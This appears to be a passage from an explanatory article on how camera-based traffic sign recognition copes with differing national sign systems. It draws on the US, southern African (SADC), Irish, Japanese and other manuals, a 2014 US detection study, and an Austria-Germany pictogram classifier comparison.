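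The Texas design adds a three-inch red border around the outside of the standard 30-by-36-inch sign, enlarging it to 36 by 42 inches. National rules call for a border in the same colour as the lettering. On a strict reading they hardly allow a red one, though the Texas design keeps the standard sign intact inside the border.

Road tests support the use of the red border. Hawkins, Garg and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluation of Traffic Control Devices*, measured drivers' speeds before and after changes to the signs, at four sites for short-term effects and three for long-term ones. They found a benefit and recommended the border where a limit drops on the approach to a town. These tests concerned human drivers, and a border that draws a driver's attention could still confuse a classifier that has never seen it. The classifier should ignore the border, since the speed limit is the same with or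 without it.

A developer could easily overlook the red-bordered speed limit sign, because the size table in the 2025 Texas manual lists the plain sign with no red-bordered version beside it. The drawing of the red-bordered sign is in a separate design book. That book's web page, TxDOT's *Standard Highway Sign Designs for Texas (SHSD)*, lists the revision that contains the drawing.

### A European method on American roads

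By 2013 some researchers thought sign detection was nearly solved. That year 18 teams entered the German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark, a contest with 900 images and 1,206 signs. One of the leading teams found every prohibitory sign with no false alarms. In *Traffic sign detection for U.S. roads*, Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi (2014) asked whether that team's method would work in the United States.

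The method, known as integral channel features, came from pedestrian detection. It first turns a photograph into ten "channels", each of which is a picture of one property. Three hold lightness and colour, and one holds the strength of edges in any direction. The other six each hold the edges that run in one direction:

Q<sub>θ</sub>(x, y) = G(x, y) · 1[Θ(x, y) = θ]

G is the strength of the edge at a pixel, Θ is the edge's direction rounded to one of six angles, and the bracket equals 1 if that direction is θ and 0 otherwise. For instance, the channel for vertical edges is bright along the left and right sides of a rectangle and dark elsewhere.

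Each feature is the sum of one channel over one small rectangle. The team shrank every training sign to 15 by 15 pixels, which allowed 3,025 rectangles per channel and 30,250 features in total. A learning procedure called AdaBoost selected the useful features and combined them into many small decision trees. To save time, the detector worked in three stages. The first used ten trees to discard most of the image, the second used 100, and the third usually used 300 to 600. To find signs of different sizes, the program slid a 15-pixel window over the photograph at different scales.

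The team first tested its own version on the German prohibitory signs. The program found 93% of them with 0.07 false alarms per image, which was worse than the original but good enough to show that it worked.

The American images came from the LISA Traffic Sign Dataset, named after the Laboratory for Intelligent and Safe Automobiles at the University of California, San Diego. It had 6,610 images containing 7,855 labelled signs in 49 classes, and the team described it as the only public collection of American signs. Many images were grey-scale, so only 3,156 labelled signs could be used to train a method that needs colour. The team recorded an extension for testing, with 1,326 labelled signs in 15 classes.

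Møgelmose and colleagues thus trained the detector on American signs before they tested it. Whatever went wrong, it wasn't that the detector had seen only German ones. They treated all speed limits as one group, whatever the number, and did the same for all yellow diamonds:

| Measure | Stop signs | Warning signs | Speed limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs found | 93.6% | 89.2% | 47.7% |
| False alarms per image | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.64 |
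| Area under precision-recall curve | 0.975 | 0.944 | 0.235 |

The last row shows how well a detector avoids false alarms as it finds more signs, with 1 as a perfect score. The scores for stop and warning signs were about the same as those for European signs. For speed limits, the detector missed more than half of the signs and raised about 18 times as many false alarms. At that rate, it would raise about 49 false alarms every second on video at 30 frames a second.

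The detector also made different kinds of mistakes with speed limit signs than with stop and warning signs. The stop and warning signs it missed were usually small or badly lit, and its false alarms for them tended to look somewhat like signs. The speed limit signs it missed were often perfectly clear, and its false alarms for speed limit signs "could be anything". The team tried including a margin around each training sign to make the edges stand out, but this didn't help.

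The slightly weaker copy of the German method can't explain the gap, since the same program did well on stop signs. A shortage of examples could explain part of it, but the totals don't show how many of the 3,156 training signs were speed limits. Earlier attempts suggest that the signs themselves are hard to detect. The paper cites one detector designed for American speed limits that found around 90% of them but raised several false alarms per image.

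### Why a white rectangle is hard to find

Møgelmose and colleagues blamed the sign's plain shape and lack of colour, and the way the method works supports their explanation. A stop sign produces a large sum in a colour channel, and few other roadside objects are that red. White has almost no colour, so in those channels the sign looks like concrete, cloud or a parked van. The edge channels help little more, because a rectangle has vertical and horizontal edges, as do windows, doors and billboards. The slanting edges of a diamond are fairly rare in a street scene.

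The remaining features, the border and the lettering, nearly vanish when a sign 30 inches wide shrinks to 15 pixels, because each pixel then covers two inches. FHWA recommends a black border of half to three quarters of an inch for that width, which is at most three eighths of a pixel. Four-inch letters would be about two pixels tall, too small to form recognisable words, and the digits change from one speed limit to the next. Driving closer doesn't help, because this detector shrinks a nearby sign to the same 15 pixels.

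The red border on the Texas sign would have been easier to detect. At the same reduction, a three-inch border on a 36-inch-wide sign covers one and a quarter pixels on each side, and the detector can use its colour.

The test also left out the hardest part of the problem, which is telling apart signs such as SPEED LIMIT and DO NOT PASS after a detector has found white rectangles of the right proportions. According to Møgelmose and colleagues, no system in 2014 could handle the many American signs built on that template.

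### What tracking added

The same paper tested whether linking detections across video frames would help. A Kalman filter predicted each sign's position in the next frame, and a matching procedure paired the predictions with new detections. The system announced a sign only after three consecutive detections. It stopped tracking a sign that disappeared for more than two frames or was missing from over 40% of frames.

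The system tracked 76 of the 77 stop signs and 60 of the 62 warning signs in the video, with only three false tracks. Tracking also counted each physical sign once, so a car wouldn't respond repeatedly to the same stop sign. The team concluded that good tracking probably matters more than the last two or three percentage points of detection.

It didn't try tracking on speed limit signs, because the detector found too few of them. As a rough estimate, if frames were independent, the chance of detecting a stop sign in three given consecutive frames would be 0.936³, or 82%, compared with 0.477³, or 11%, for a speed limit sign. A sign stays in view for many frames, so the system would get several chances, but frames aren't independent. A clear sign that the detector misses once is likely to be missed again, and a white window that it mistakes for a sign may well last long enough to form a track.

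### Detectors since 2014

Researchers have largely abandoned the method that failed on speed limit signs. Neural networks now learn their own features instead of summing fixed rectangles, and they can use the finer detail that becomes visible as a car approaches a sign. Cars on sale in the United States use cameras to read speed limit signs and show the limit on the dashboard.

Recent figures for American signs alone are harder to find. Qualcomm's team reported a very low miss rate from long drives, but that figure covers all kinds of sign and doesn't give the rate for white rectangles. In 2026, researchers tested how well models recognise American signs without training on any American images.

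Two features of the Qualcomm design address the weaknesses that the 2014 study exposed. Its text recognition can distinguish a speed limit from other black lettering on white, and its lidar can help find the sign. FHWA requires regulatory signs to be lit or to reflect light back towards its source, and most are reflective. A reflective sign returns much more of the lidar's laser light than a white wall or van does, even though all three may appear the same colour in a camera image. Lidar raised the system's overall detection score only slightly, but that average includes the red and yellow signs that a camera already finds easily.

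## The southern African manual and the shortage of data from its roads

South Africa and many of its neighbours use signs that look largely European, with red-bordered triangles for warnings and red-ringed discs for prohibitions. But a camera system trained in Europe or America would not have learned the region's rules about yellow backgrounds and the panels under signs. It's hard to tell how much this matters on the road, because none of the best-known collections of sign photographs is devoted to a southern African country.

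### Two manuals become one

South Africa published its first signs manual in 1970 and decided in 1981 to revise it thoroughly, according to *Development and introduction revised road traffic signing system South Africa*. The revised manual came out in January 1993. The Southern African Transport and Communications Commission had already issued a regional manual in November 1990. Both manuals followed European practice, but the South African one had many more types of sign.

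The two manuals merged under the Southern African Development Community (SADC), whose members decided in Lusaka in June 1995 to harmonise their signs. South Africa offered to do the work, and a committee from Lesotho, Malawi, Namibia and South Africa supervised it, according to the preface to the joint manual (Southern African Transport and Communications Commission, 2012). In a transport protocol of August 1996, members agreed to cooperate on minimum standards for signs, signals and road markings, according to AARoads Wiki's *SADC Road Traffic Signs Manual*. The joint manual appeared in 1998, and a regional committee approved it in March 1999.

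The merger left some differences in place. Several chapters end with "national variants", which include mirror-image signs for Angola, where people drive on the right, and Portuguese wording for Angola and Mozambique. States may also use their own symbols for facilities such as police stations.

### Which states use it

The manual has a signature page for the transport ministers of 14 states, dated 1999, but the digitised version shows no signatures. The page therefore shows which states the manual was meant for, but doesn't prove that they adopted it. *Road signs in the Southern African Development Community*, an online encyclopaedia article, lists ten countries that use the manual: Botswana, Eswatini, Lesotho, Malawi, Mozambique, Namibia, South Africa, Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The other four states on the signature page are Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Mauritius and Seychelles.

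National law is better evidence. South Africa's road traffic regulations, in the chapter *Road Traffic Signs and General Speed Limit*, require authorities to display signs "substantially in conformity" with the SADC manual. Namibia's regulations in the Government Gazette (1997) refer to the older South African manual because the joint SADC manual didn't exist yet.

The third edition of the manual, dated May 2012, appears to be the latest. AARoads Wiki describes it as the most recent, and the South African association SARTSMA offers the manual for download on its *South African Road Traffic Signs Manuals* page. The text is older than the date suggests, because the 2012 edition is a digitised and corrected version of a work with a 1998 copyright. It still gives 31 December 2000 as the date by which South African signs must conform.

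### Shapes, colours and roadworks

The Southern African Transport and Communications Commission generally uses shape to separate the main classes of sign and colour to separate the groups within a class:

| Group | Usual shape | Permanent colours | Temporary colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (stop, yield, no entry, one way) | Varies | Mostly white on red | Unchanged |
| Command | Circle | White on blue | Black on yellow |
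| Prohibition | Circle | Black on white, red border | Black on yellow, red border |
| Reservation, such as bus lanes | Rectangle | White on blue, white border | Black on yellow, black border |
| Comprehensive, such as the start of a freeway | Rectangle | White on blue, red border | Black on yellow, red border |
| Warning | Triangle | Black on white, red border | Black on yellow, red border |
| Guidance and information | Rectangle | Depend on the type of road or destination | Mostly black on yellow |

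The shape of a regulatory sign also shows whom the rule binds. Command and prohibition discs are mandatory, while rectangular signs are conditional and bind only drivers who choose to use the lane, parking place or road in question. A comprehensive sign applies several rules at once.

A yellow background marks a temporary sign, for example at roadworks or the scene of an accident. If a temporary sign conflicts with a permanent one, South African law gives precedence to the temporary sign. So if a road crew puts up a yellow 60 km/h disc but leaves a white 100 km/h disc nearby, the limit is 60 km/h.

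This rule could cause errors in a classifier built for Europe. Swedish prohibition signs are yellow all year round and German ones are white, so a developer who sells cars in both countries has good reason to train the software to ignore the background colour. In South Africa, that software could read both numbers correctly but be unable to determine which one applies. To avoid this error, it would have to report the background colour separately.

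### Symbols first, words if necessary

The manual uses symbols rather than words where possible, and it keeps Portuguese wording to a minimum. If no symbol exists for a rule or warning, South African regulations allow words on a sign of the standard shape and colours, in letters at least 70 mm high. Drivers can read 70 mm letters from about 25 metres, according to the American rule of thumb for legibility, and a car at 60 km/h covers that distance in 1.5 seconds.

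An authority that makes a regulatory sign of this kind must report it at once to the committee responsible for signs, so that the committee can design a symbol for general use. American agencies can keep creating word signs without this step. A fixed list of classes should therefore cover more of the regulatory signs in southern Africa than in the United States, if authorities follow the procedure.

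The manual adopts the German DIN 1451 alphabets for its lettering, and speed-limit signs use a version with thicker strokes. The digits should be fairly similar to those in the training data of a classifier trained on German speed limits.

### Two kinds of panel

SADC's *Regulatory Signs* (2012), the manual's second chapter, distinguishes two kinds of panel that can appear under a regulatory sign. A secondary message has the same colours as the main sign and changes its rule, for example by restricting a speed limit to one class of vehicle or a turn ban to certain hours. A supplementary plate adds information such as a distance, and is black on white, or black on yellow if temporary. The main sign should mean the same without the supplementary plate.

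In principle, before reading the text, software could use a panel's colours to decide whether the panel alters the rule. This is easiest under a command disc, where a secondary message is white on blue. Under a prohibition disc, both kinds of panel are black on white and differ in colour only at the border, which is red on a secondary message and black on a supplementary plate. The border is among the first details lost in a small or blurred image.

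Some supplementary plates do change the rule, however. An authority may put up a weight limit sign long before the restriction begins, with a plate such as "At Oliviershoek Pass in 85 km". Without the plate, the limit would apply where the sign stands. A navigation system that ignored supplementary plates would therefore treat the road as closed to a heavy lorry 85 km too early.

Secondary messages also multiply the number of possible signs. An authority can attach any of them to almost any control, command, prohibition or reservation sign, although SADC expects most combinations never to appear. Prohibition signs are numbered R201 to R242. With 42 discs and, say, 20 secondary messages, one class per combination would mean 840 classes. Recognising the disc and the panel separately, like the layers of an animal warning, would take only 62.

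To end a restriction, an authority can repeat the original sign with a red cross over it. A classifier trained without examples of the cross might classify this sign as the start of the restriction instead of its end. This problem does not arise with speed limits, because only a new speed-limit sign may change them.

### Five signs compared

| Sign | SADC | Vienna Convention | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
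| Stop | Red octagon | Red octagon | Red octagon |
| Speed limit | Red-ringed disc, km/h | Red-ringed disc, the country's own unit | White rectangle with words, mph |
| One way | White arrow on red | White arrow on blue | White arrow on black, with words |
| No lorries | Red-ringed disc with a slash | Red-ringed disc, slash optional | Red ring and slash on a white square |
| No overtaking | Red-ringed disc, valid for 500 m | Red-ringed disc, usually valid to the next intersection | DO NOT PASS on a white rectangle |

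The stop sign should cause the least trouble, though it has a variant with a yield triangle and a left-turn arrow below the octagon. Drivers turning left there only have to give way. A left-turning car that recognized only the octagon would stop when it didn't need to, which is fairly safe but could surprise the driver behind.

A system trained on European speed limits should also recognise the permanent SADC version, because the ring and digits are similar. The main difference is that in southern Africa, as in the United States, a limit stays in force past intersections until another speed-limit sign changes it. SADC recommends a sign at every change of limit, partly because drivers may find it hard to tell what class of road they are on. Where authorities follow this advice, a car less often needs to infer an implicit limit.

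The one-way sign differs most visibly from its European counterpart. The manual puts it in the control group, so it is red, whereas a European system is trained to recognize a blue sign. The closest match on a European class list might be "no entry", which is also white on red. A car that confused the two signs would not enter a street it was allowed to use.

The slash on the lorry sign is a smaller change, but it covers part of the pictogram. The manual lets it slope in either direction, whichever hides less of the symbol. European countries that follow the 1971 Agreement leave the slash off signs of this type, so a classifier trained on their signs would have learned the lorry symbol without it.

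The important difference in the no-overtaking sign is how far the ban extends, which cannot be read from an image of the sign. In the southern African manual, the ban covers 500 metres beyond the sign, which a car at 100 km/h drives in 18 seconds. Software that follows the Convention's default, under which the ban ends at the next intersection, will lift the ban 300 metres too soon if there is an intersection after 200 metres. If the next intersection is two kilometres away and no other sign ends the ban, the software will enforce it for an extra 1.5 km.

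For a longer ban, authorities must repeat the sign every 500 metres. A three-kilometre ban needs six signs, the first of which may carry a plate reading "For 3 km". If a lorry hides one of the later signs, a recognition system that hasn't read the plate will wrongly classify 500 metres of road as open to overtaking.

### Photographs from the region

Zhao and colleagues compare their worldwide collection, TS-1M, with 22 earlier ones. One of these, from the street-photograph company Mapillary, is also worldwide. The other 21 each come from a single country: one from Russia, one from Turkey, seven from the rest of Europe, eight from the rest of Asia, four from the Americas, and none from Africa.

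The table includes a Canadian collection with only 204 images, so size doesn't explain the gap. It also includes collections from poorer countries, such as Bangladesh, with 8,386 images in 13 classes, and Iran, with 16,421 images in 43 classes.

But the table covers only "mainstream" datasets, so it can't establish that no southern African images exist. Researchers have trained classifiers on signs from Nigeria and Ethiopia, which are outside SADC, and neither country appears in the table. A South African thesis or a small upload to a data-sharing site could also be missing. Carmakers and their suppliers have private collections too. Qualcomm's covers more than 60 countries, some of which may well be in the region.

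Zhao and colleagues include Africa among the regions covered by TS-1M, a worldwide collection, but the African signs could come from Egypt or Kenya, which don't use the SADC manual. Determining how well the collection represents the manual's signs would require a count by country, and preferably also by class.

Even if the TS-1M test set includes southern African signs, overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model recognizes them. If 0.5% of the 233,611 test images came from SADC states, that would be about 1,170 images, or an average of fewer than three for each of the 454 classes. A model could misclassify them all and lose only half a percentage point of overall accuracy.

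The labels matter as much as the number of images. If a collection puts white and yellow speed-limit signs in the same class, a classifier can score perfectly without learning to recognise temporary signs. It can also score perfectly without learning to recognise the panel below a disc if the label describes only the disc.

### What a regional test would take

Without test results, it is unknown whether recognition is poor in southern Africa. The shared shapes and German lettering suggest that a European system would cope with many of the common signs, but the red one-way sign, the red crosses and the yellow backgrounds suggest it would also make errors that wouldn't occur in Europe. These are inferences from the manual and don't provide an error rate.

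Measuring the error rate would take far fewer photographs than training a new system. For a simple random sample of *n* signs, the 95% margin of error on an accuracy *p* is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If a system labels 95% of signs correctly, about 460 signs are enough to measure that figure to within two percentage points. They must be separate physical signs, because 30 frames of the same sign are nearly identical and add little information.

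A random sample of that size would consist mostly of common signs, however, which a European system is most likely to recognize already. To test the system on unusual signs, a tester would need to seek them out. Fifty examples each of 60 types would come to 3,000 signs, still fewer than in most of the single-country collections in the table. Fifty examples would give only a rough accuracy figure for each type, with a margin of error of about six percentage points at 95% accuracy.

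The photographs should also come from several countries. A test confined to South Africa would miss Angola's mirror-image signs and the Portuguese wording in Mozambique. It could miss older designs too, since the manual lets each state set a deadline for replacing signs and recommends replacing them gradually, through routine maintenance and new construction.

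## Countries that mix the systems

Many countries have borrowed from more than one of the three systems. Ireland, for example, puts speed limits on European discs but warns of sharp bends with American yellow diamonds. Japan, China, Brazil and Canada combine the systems in other ways and add designs of their own. Because a single country may need parts of both a European and an American recogniser, a developer can't build one of each and switch between them at a border.

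### Three rules in eight versions

| | Stop | Maximum speed | No overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention | Red octagon, "STOP" or the national word | Red-ringed disc, national unit | Red-ringed disc, bar optional |
| United States | Red octagon, STOP | White rectangle, SPEED LIMIT, mph | White rectangle, DO NOT PASS |
| SADC | Red octagon | Red-ringed disc, km/h | Red-ringed disc, valid for 500 m |
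| Ireland | Red octagon, "Stop" | Red-ringed disc with "km/h" below the number | Red-ringed disc with a bar, length on a plate |
| Japan | Red triangle, point down, 止まれ; newer signs add STOP | Red-ringed disc, blue digits, km/h not shown | Red-ringed disc; a plate widens the ban |
| China | Red octagon, 停 | Red-ringed disc, km/h not shown | Red-ringed disc |
| Brazil | Red octagon, PARE | Red-ringed disc with "km/h" | Red-ringed disc with a bar |
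| Canada | Red octagon, STOP, ARRÊT or both | White rectangle, MAXIMUM, km/h | Red ring and bar on a white rectangle |

The stop sign varies least. Only Japan uses a shape other than the octagon, so a classifier that has learned the red octagon can recognise the sign elsewhere, even when the text is in Chinese or Portuguese. Speed limit signs have two quite different frames and often omit the unit. No-overtaking signs look fairly similar outside the United States, but the bans differ in how far they extend and what they forbid.

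### Ireland

Ireland uses European-style regulatory signs and American-style warning signs. The *Road Traffic (Traffic Signs) Regulations 2025* (Irish Statute Book, 2025) put prohibitions and limits on white discs with red borders, and most mandatory orders on blue discs. In the Department of Transport's *Warning Signs* (2019), a chapter of the national manual, most warnings are black on a yellow diamond, and roadworks warnings are orange. The department reissued that chapter and the one on regulatory signs in December 2024.

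Ireland also has two official languages. Text on a warning sign must be in Irish and English, either together or on a pair of signs. The give-way triangle may read "Yield", "Yield Right of Way" or "Géill Slí", so the Irish words can appear there alone. That should cause little trouble for machine recognition, because the triangle already identifies the sign.

Plates under a sign are harder for machines to interpret because the rule depends on their words. The signs that ban turning left, turning right or going straight ahead can each carry one of seven messages about exceptions, such as "Except Buses and Taxis" with the Irish "Ach Amháin Busanna agus Tacsaithe". That makes 21 combinations, not counting plates that give times. A system that reads only English can still interpret the messages, since each appears in both languages.

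Irish signs also show why a classifier can't always ignore the frame around a pictogram. According to the Irish manual's *Regulatory Signs* (2019), symbols similar to those on the discs for height, weight and other limits appear on yellow diamonds earlier along the road. The diamond warns a lorry driver of the limit in time to take another route, and the disc marks the point that a lorry over the limit must not pass. A classifier that had learned to treat a cow in a diamond and a cow in a triangle as the same warning would confuse the advance warning with the limit itself if it ignored the frame here too.

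The same chapter sets rules to preserve the outlines of stop and yield signs. These signs may not have a backing board, and any sign mounted on the back of a stop or yield sign must be small enough to leave its outline intact. Most other Irish signs may go on a grey backing board, so a disc can appear in a camera image either alone or inside a rectangle.

For overtaking bans, the chapter requires a plate, which normally gives the length of the ban. If there are junctions along the way, the authority must repeat the sign after each one with the remaining distance. A car therefore needs to know a national default, such as the 500 metres in southern Africa, only if it reads the disc but not the plate. In that case, a default borrowed from another country could be wrong.

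### Japan

Japan's warning signs are yellow diamonds, like America's, and its speed limit signs are red-ringed discs, like Europe's. The national order on signs, *道路標識、区画線及び道路標示に関する命令* (1960), from the Prime Minister's Office and the Ministry of Construction, fixes the designs in an annex but lets local ordinances set the dimensions of some guide and warning signs. The order also has different bodies install different signs. For example, road authorities install warning signs and height limits, while prefectural public safety commissions install lorry bans. A mapmaker who wanted official records of every sign on a road would probably have to ask both.

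Japan's stop sign was a yellow octagon from 1950 and a red octagon from 1960, according to Wikipedia's *Road signs in Japan*. A red triangle replaced the octagon in 1963, ahead of the 1964 Tokyo Olympics. In 2016, with another Olympics approaching, the National Police Agency considered going back to an octagon. The Japan Times (2017) reported that the agency decided to keep the triangle after surveying about 500 foreign drivers, who recognised the triangle more easily. The agency instead added the English word "STOP" below the Japanese.

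The survey is reasonable evidence about tourists, but not about software. A person who sees an unfamiliar red sign at a junction can also use the stop line, the road layout and other drivers' behaviour to interpret it. A classifier given only a cropped image of the sign lacks this context.

Japan had roughly 1.7 million stop signs in 2017 and planned to replace them gradually. Tokyo police intended to change about 35,000 of the city's 140,000 before the Olympics, according to Kyodo News' *Japan begins introducing English road signs ahead of Olympics* (2017). The other three quarters would still have had no English. A developer needs photographs of both designs in the same class, and a system that relies on the word "STOP" will miss the older signs.

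Japan also distinguishes overtaking in general from crossing to the other side of the road to overtake. Kanagawa Prefectural Police's *Pavement Markings* shows a road marking that bans drivers from entering the right-hand part of the road to overtake. Traffic in Japan keeps left, so the right-hand part is normally for oncoming vehicles. One version of the marking applies to drivers in both lanes, and another only to those in one lane. A round roadside sign imposes the same limited ban, and a plate reading 追越し禁止 extends it to all overtaking.

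Most plates narrow a rule, so a system that ignores them is usually too cautious. This Japanese plate widens the rule, so a car that recognised the disc but ignored the plate could pass a slow vehicle within its own half of the road where all overtaking was forbidden.

### China, Brazil and Canada

China follows European shapes quite closely. The main difference is that its warning signs are yellow triangles with black borders instead of red borders. A detector trained on European signs may rely on the red border to find triangles. China also uses single characters where other countries use words, with 停 on the stop sign and 让 on the give-way triangle.

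Brazil signed the Convention in 1968 but never ratified it. It uses yellow diamonds for warnings and red-ringed discs for both speed limits and mandatory orders. Its stop sign reads "PARE".

Canada's signs are closer to those of the United States, with white rectangles for speed limits and yellow diamonds for warnings. But the speed limit sign reads "MAXIMUM", and the limit is in km/h. British Columbia and parts of Ontario print the unit, while many other places leave it out. Stop signs are in English, French or both, depending on the province and area. Canada also marks compulsory movements with a green circle, where European signs use a blue disc and American signs use the word "ONLY". A recognition system trained on those European or American signs will have had no examples of the green circle.

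The most dangerous difference for a car entering Canada from the United States is the unit used for speed limits. If the car's software read a limit of 100 km/h as 100 mph, it would set a limit of 161 km/h. Some signs near the border give the limit in both units, which helps American drivers but requires software to choose between two numbers.

### Four kinds of difference

Some signs give the same rule in different forms. The Irish disc with "50 km/h" and the Canadian rectangle with "MAXIMUM 50" set the same limit, but they share little except the digits. A detector trained on red rings is likely to miss the Canadian sign, so the classifier never receives an image of it. Training on photographs from Canada can correct this, because the software already has the right rule and only needs to learn another appearance for it.

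Photographs alone aren't enough to distinguish signs that look alike but give different rules. In Brazil, a black bicycle inside a red ring reserves the road or lane for bicycles, while in Germany it bans bicycles but allows cars. A car trained only on German signs could label the Brazilian sign "no bicycles" with high confidence and drive into a bicycle lane.

Adding Brazilian photographs to the training set would give two almost identical images contradictory labels. The classifier's estimate P(*c* | *x*) depends only on the image, so it can't label the same image differently for different countries. One solution is to add the country *k* as an input and estimate P(*c* | *x*, *k*). Another is to have the classifier output "bicycle in a red ring" and then look up the meaning in a table of national rules.

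CityLab's *Japan Might Change All Its Stop Signs for Confused Foreigners* (2016) noted that Japan's stop sign resembles the yield signs of the United States and other countries. The Japanese triangle is solid red and the others have white centres, but from far away a camera may capture only the outline. A car whose software classified the stop sign as a yield sign would slow down and then carry on if the road looked clear, although the law requires a full stop. The opposite mistake, in which a car with software trained in Japan stops at a European yield sign, is less serious.

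Other signs have no counterpart in the system a classifier was trained on. Japan has a slow-down sign, a white triangle with a red border and the word 徐行. The National Police Agency's *Follow the rules and drive safely in Japan* gives a guideline of 10 km/h or less, slow enough to stop immediately. The widely used German collection has no class for this instruction. The closest match is "give way", which would let a car cross an empty junction much faster. Kanagawa Prefectural Police also list signs that order drivers to sound the horn at one place or throughout a zone, and the German collection has no class for these either.

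A class for the slow-down sign could easily be added to the list, but it would be hard to collect enough photographs of the sign. The Japan Times put the number of such signs at about 1,000, or one for every 1,700 stop signs. A survey car that photographed both kinds in proportion to their numbers would record about 85,000 stop signs for every 50 slow-down signs.

Finally, a rule can depend on national law rather than on anything the camera sees. For example, Ireland's rural speed limit sign is a white disc with a black border and diagonal black stripes, but no number. According to the Road Safety Authority's *Rural Speed Limit sign*, the disc meant a maximum of 80 km/h when it appeared on minor roads in 2015. On 7 February 2025, the default limit on many of those roads fell to 60 km/h, and the meaning of the disc changed with it. *Road Traffic (Signs) (Speed Limits) Regulations 2024* (Irish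 Statute Book, 2024) made the change by reassigning the old 80 km/h design to the 60 km/h limit. The 2025 regulations keep the new meaning.

A classifier could identify this sign correctly on both 6 and 7 February, but from 7 February the car would use a speed limit 20 km/h too high until someone updated the table that links the sign to a speed. New photographs would not fix this. The error could be serious, since the RSA estimates that nine out of ten pedestrians struck at 80 km/h die, compared with five out of ten at 60 km/h.

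A car built for Germany could make an even larger mistake. There, a white disc with black diagonal stripes ends posted speed limits and overtaking bans, and the usual rural limit is 100 km/h. Software that applied German law to the Irish disc would allow 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 60. The Irish disc is also smaller, with a standard diameter of 450 mm compared with 600 mm for the ordinary 60 km/h disc, so a camera must be a quarter closer for the sign to span the same number of pixels.

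Units cause the same kind of problem at the Irish border. Northern Ireland sets limits in miles per hour, and the Department for Infrastructure's *The Roads (Speed Limit) (No. 3) Order (Northern Ireland) 2024 No. 11* (2024) applied limits of 20, 30, 40 and 50 mph to roads around Ballygawley, Dungannon and Newmills. Speed limit signs in the Republic use the same four numbers for kilometres per hour and print "km/h" with them, while signs in the North print only the number. A classifier with a single class for "50" needs the car's location to distinguish 50 km/h from 50 mph, which is about 80 km/h.

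### How much meaning countries share

*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the rules behind signs overlap between countries. The benchmark tests planners, the parts of self-driving systems that decide how the car should move. The researchers started from Russian traffic law, which follows the Vienna Convention, and chose 34 signs that impose an explicit duty. They left out warnings, signs whose rule depends on the time or the type of vehicle, and signs missing from Moscow's road-sign database.

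The team then looked for a "semantic equivalent" of each sign in six other countries. Turkey had equivalents for all of the signs, the United Kingdom for 97%, Italy for 94%, Germany and China for 91% each, and France for 84%. The French figure can't be a simple count, because 28 of 34 signs would be 82% and 29 would be 85%. It may be an average over groups of signs. The reference lists also vary in authority, because the team used the national standard for China but a driving school's catalogue for France and a sign maker's for Italy.

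Given these percentages, a developer who has programmed a planner to follow the Russian no-overtaking rule can probably reuse much of that code in Germany. Smirnova and colleagues conclude that their benchmark can be adapted to another country by replacing the pictures of the signs and keeping the code that checks the rules.

However, replacing the pictures is most of the work in adapting a camera-based recognition system to another country's signs. In this study, an equivalent is any sign, road marking or combination of the two that encodes the same driving rule, whatever it looks like. Japan's red triangular stop sign is therefore an equivalent of Russia's octagonal one, and an American sign with the words DO NOT PASS could match a disc showing two cars. A country could score 100% even if a classifier trained on Russian signs failed to recognise any of its signs.

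The comparison also checks only whether Russian rules exist elsewhere, so a foreign sign with no Russian counterpart doesn't lower the score. Japan's sign ordering drivers to go about 10 km/h, for example, wouldn't affect a Japanese score, although it would cause trouble for a Russian classifier. The choice of signs probably raises the percentages too, since rules limited to certain hours or vehicles are among those that vary most. None of the six countries uses the American system, so the results don't show how much meaning Russian signs share with Canadian ones.

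In simulated driving, standard planners obeyed the sign under test and reached their destination in only 2.9% to 9.0% of cases, and extra training raised one planner's rate from 5.9% to 72.3%. The planners received each sign's identity from the simulator, so the results don't test camera recognition. In a separate trial, the signs' identities were hidden from the retrained planner, but the signs stayed in the scene as anonymous objects. The share of cases in which it obeyed the sign fell from 90.3% to 28.9%. A planner would be in much the same position if the car's camera system detected a foreign sign but had no class for it.

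## Austria and Germany: a controlled test of small differences in pictograms

Austria and Germany both put warnings in red-bordered triangles and prohibitions in red-bordered discs. The pictograms inside differ slightly, as the Vienna Convention allows, but a driver from one country would have no trouble in the other. Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021), in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, tested whether the same is true of classifiers. The question mattered because a designer had proposed new Austrian pictograms that people could read more easily, and the authorities might hesitate to adopt them if cars couldn't learn to recognise them.

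### Images that differ only in the pictogram

The team compared the current Austrian pictograms, the proposed Austrian ones and the current German ones. Each set covered the same 24 classes, made up of 18 prohibitions and six warnings. Most of the prohibitions ban a type of vehicle or load, such as mopeds or dangerous goods, and two ban overtaking.

The team made its own images because photograph collections from two countries differ in cameras, weather and roads as well as pictograms, and the proposed signs weren't on any road to be photographed. It cut 14 signs, seven round and seven triangular, out of photographs of Austrian highways and added a mirror image of each. It then replaced the pictogram in each one, matching the colours and perspective of the photograph. This produced 14 images per class, or 336 for each set of pictograms.

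A program then made 250 damaged copies of every image. It applied one of ten effects, such as rain, blur or noise, and lowered the resolution to one of five levels to imitate distance. The team repeated the whole process three times:

336 images × 250 copies × 3 sets of pictograms × 3 repetitions = 756,000 images.

Every damaged image had a counterpart in each of the other two sets with the same background and rain pattern. If a classifier recognised one but not another, the difference in pictograms had to be the cause.

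The team trained two kinds of neural network. One was a small version of ResNet, a general-purpose design. The other, by Li and Wang, had scored 99.66% on the widely used German collection. For each of the three sets of pictograms, the team trained a network of each kind on each of the five levels of damage, and another of each kind on all five levels together. It ran every training three times, which produced 108 models.

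### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar designs

These are the average accuracies of the Li-Wang models trained on all levels of damage:

| Trained on | Tested on current Austrian | Tested on proposed Austrian | Tested on German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Austrian | 98.89% | 80.18% | 83.94% |
| Proposed Austrian | Not tested | 98.68% | 75.33% |
| German | 82.03% | 77.35% | 98.85% |

A model trained on current Austrian pictograms misclassified about one in 90 Austrian images but about one in six German images. The ResNet models did slightly worse overall and showed the same pattern.

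Poor image quality doesn't explain the drop. Models trained and tested on German pictograms scored 99.7% at the mildest level of damage and 94.9% at the harshest, a loss of about five points. Switching to current Austrian pictograms at the mildest level lowered the score by 18 points.

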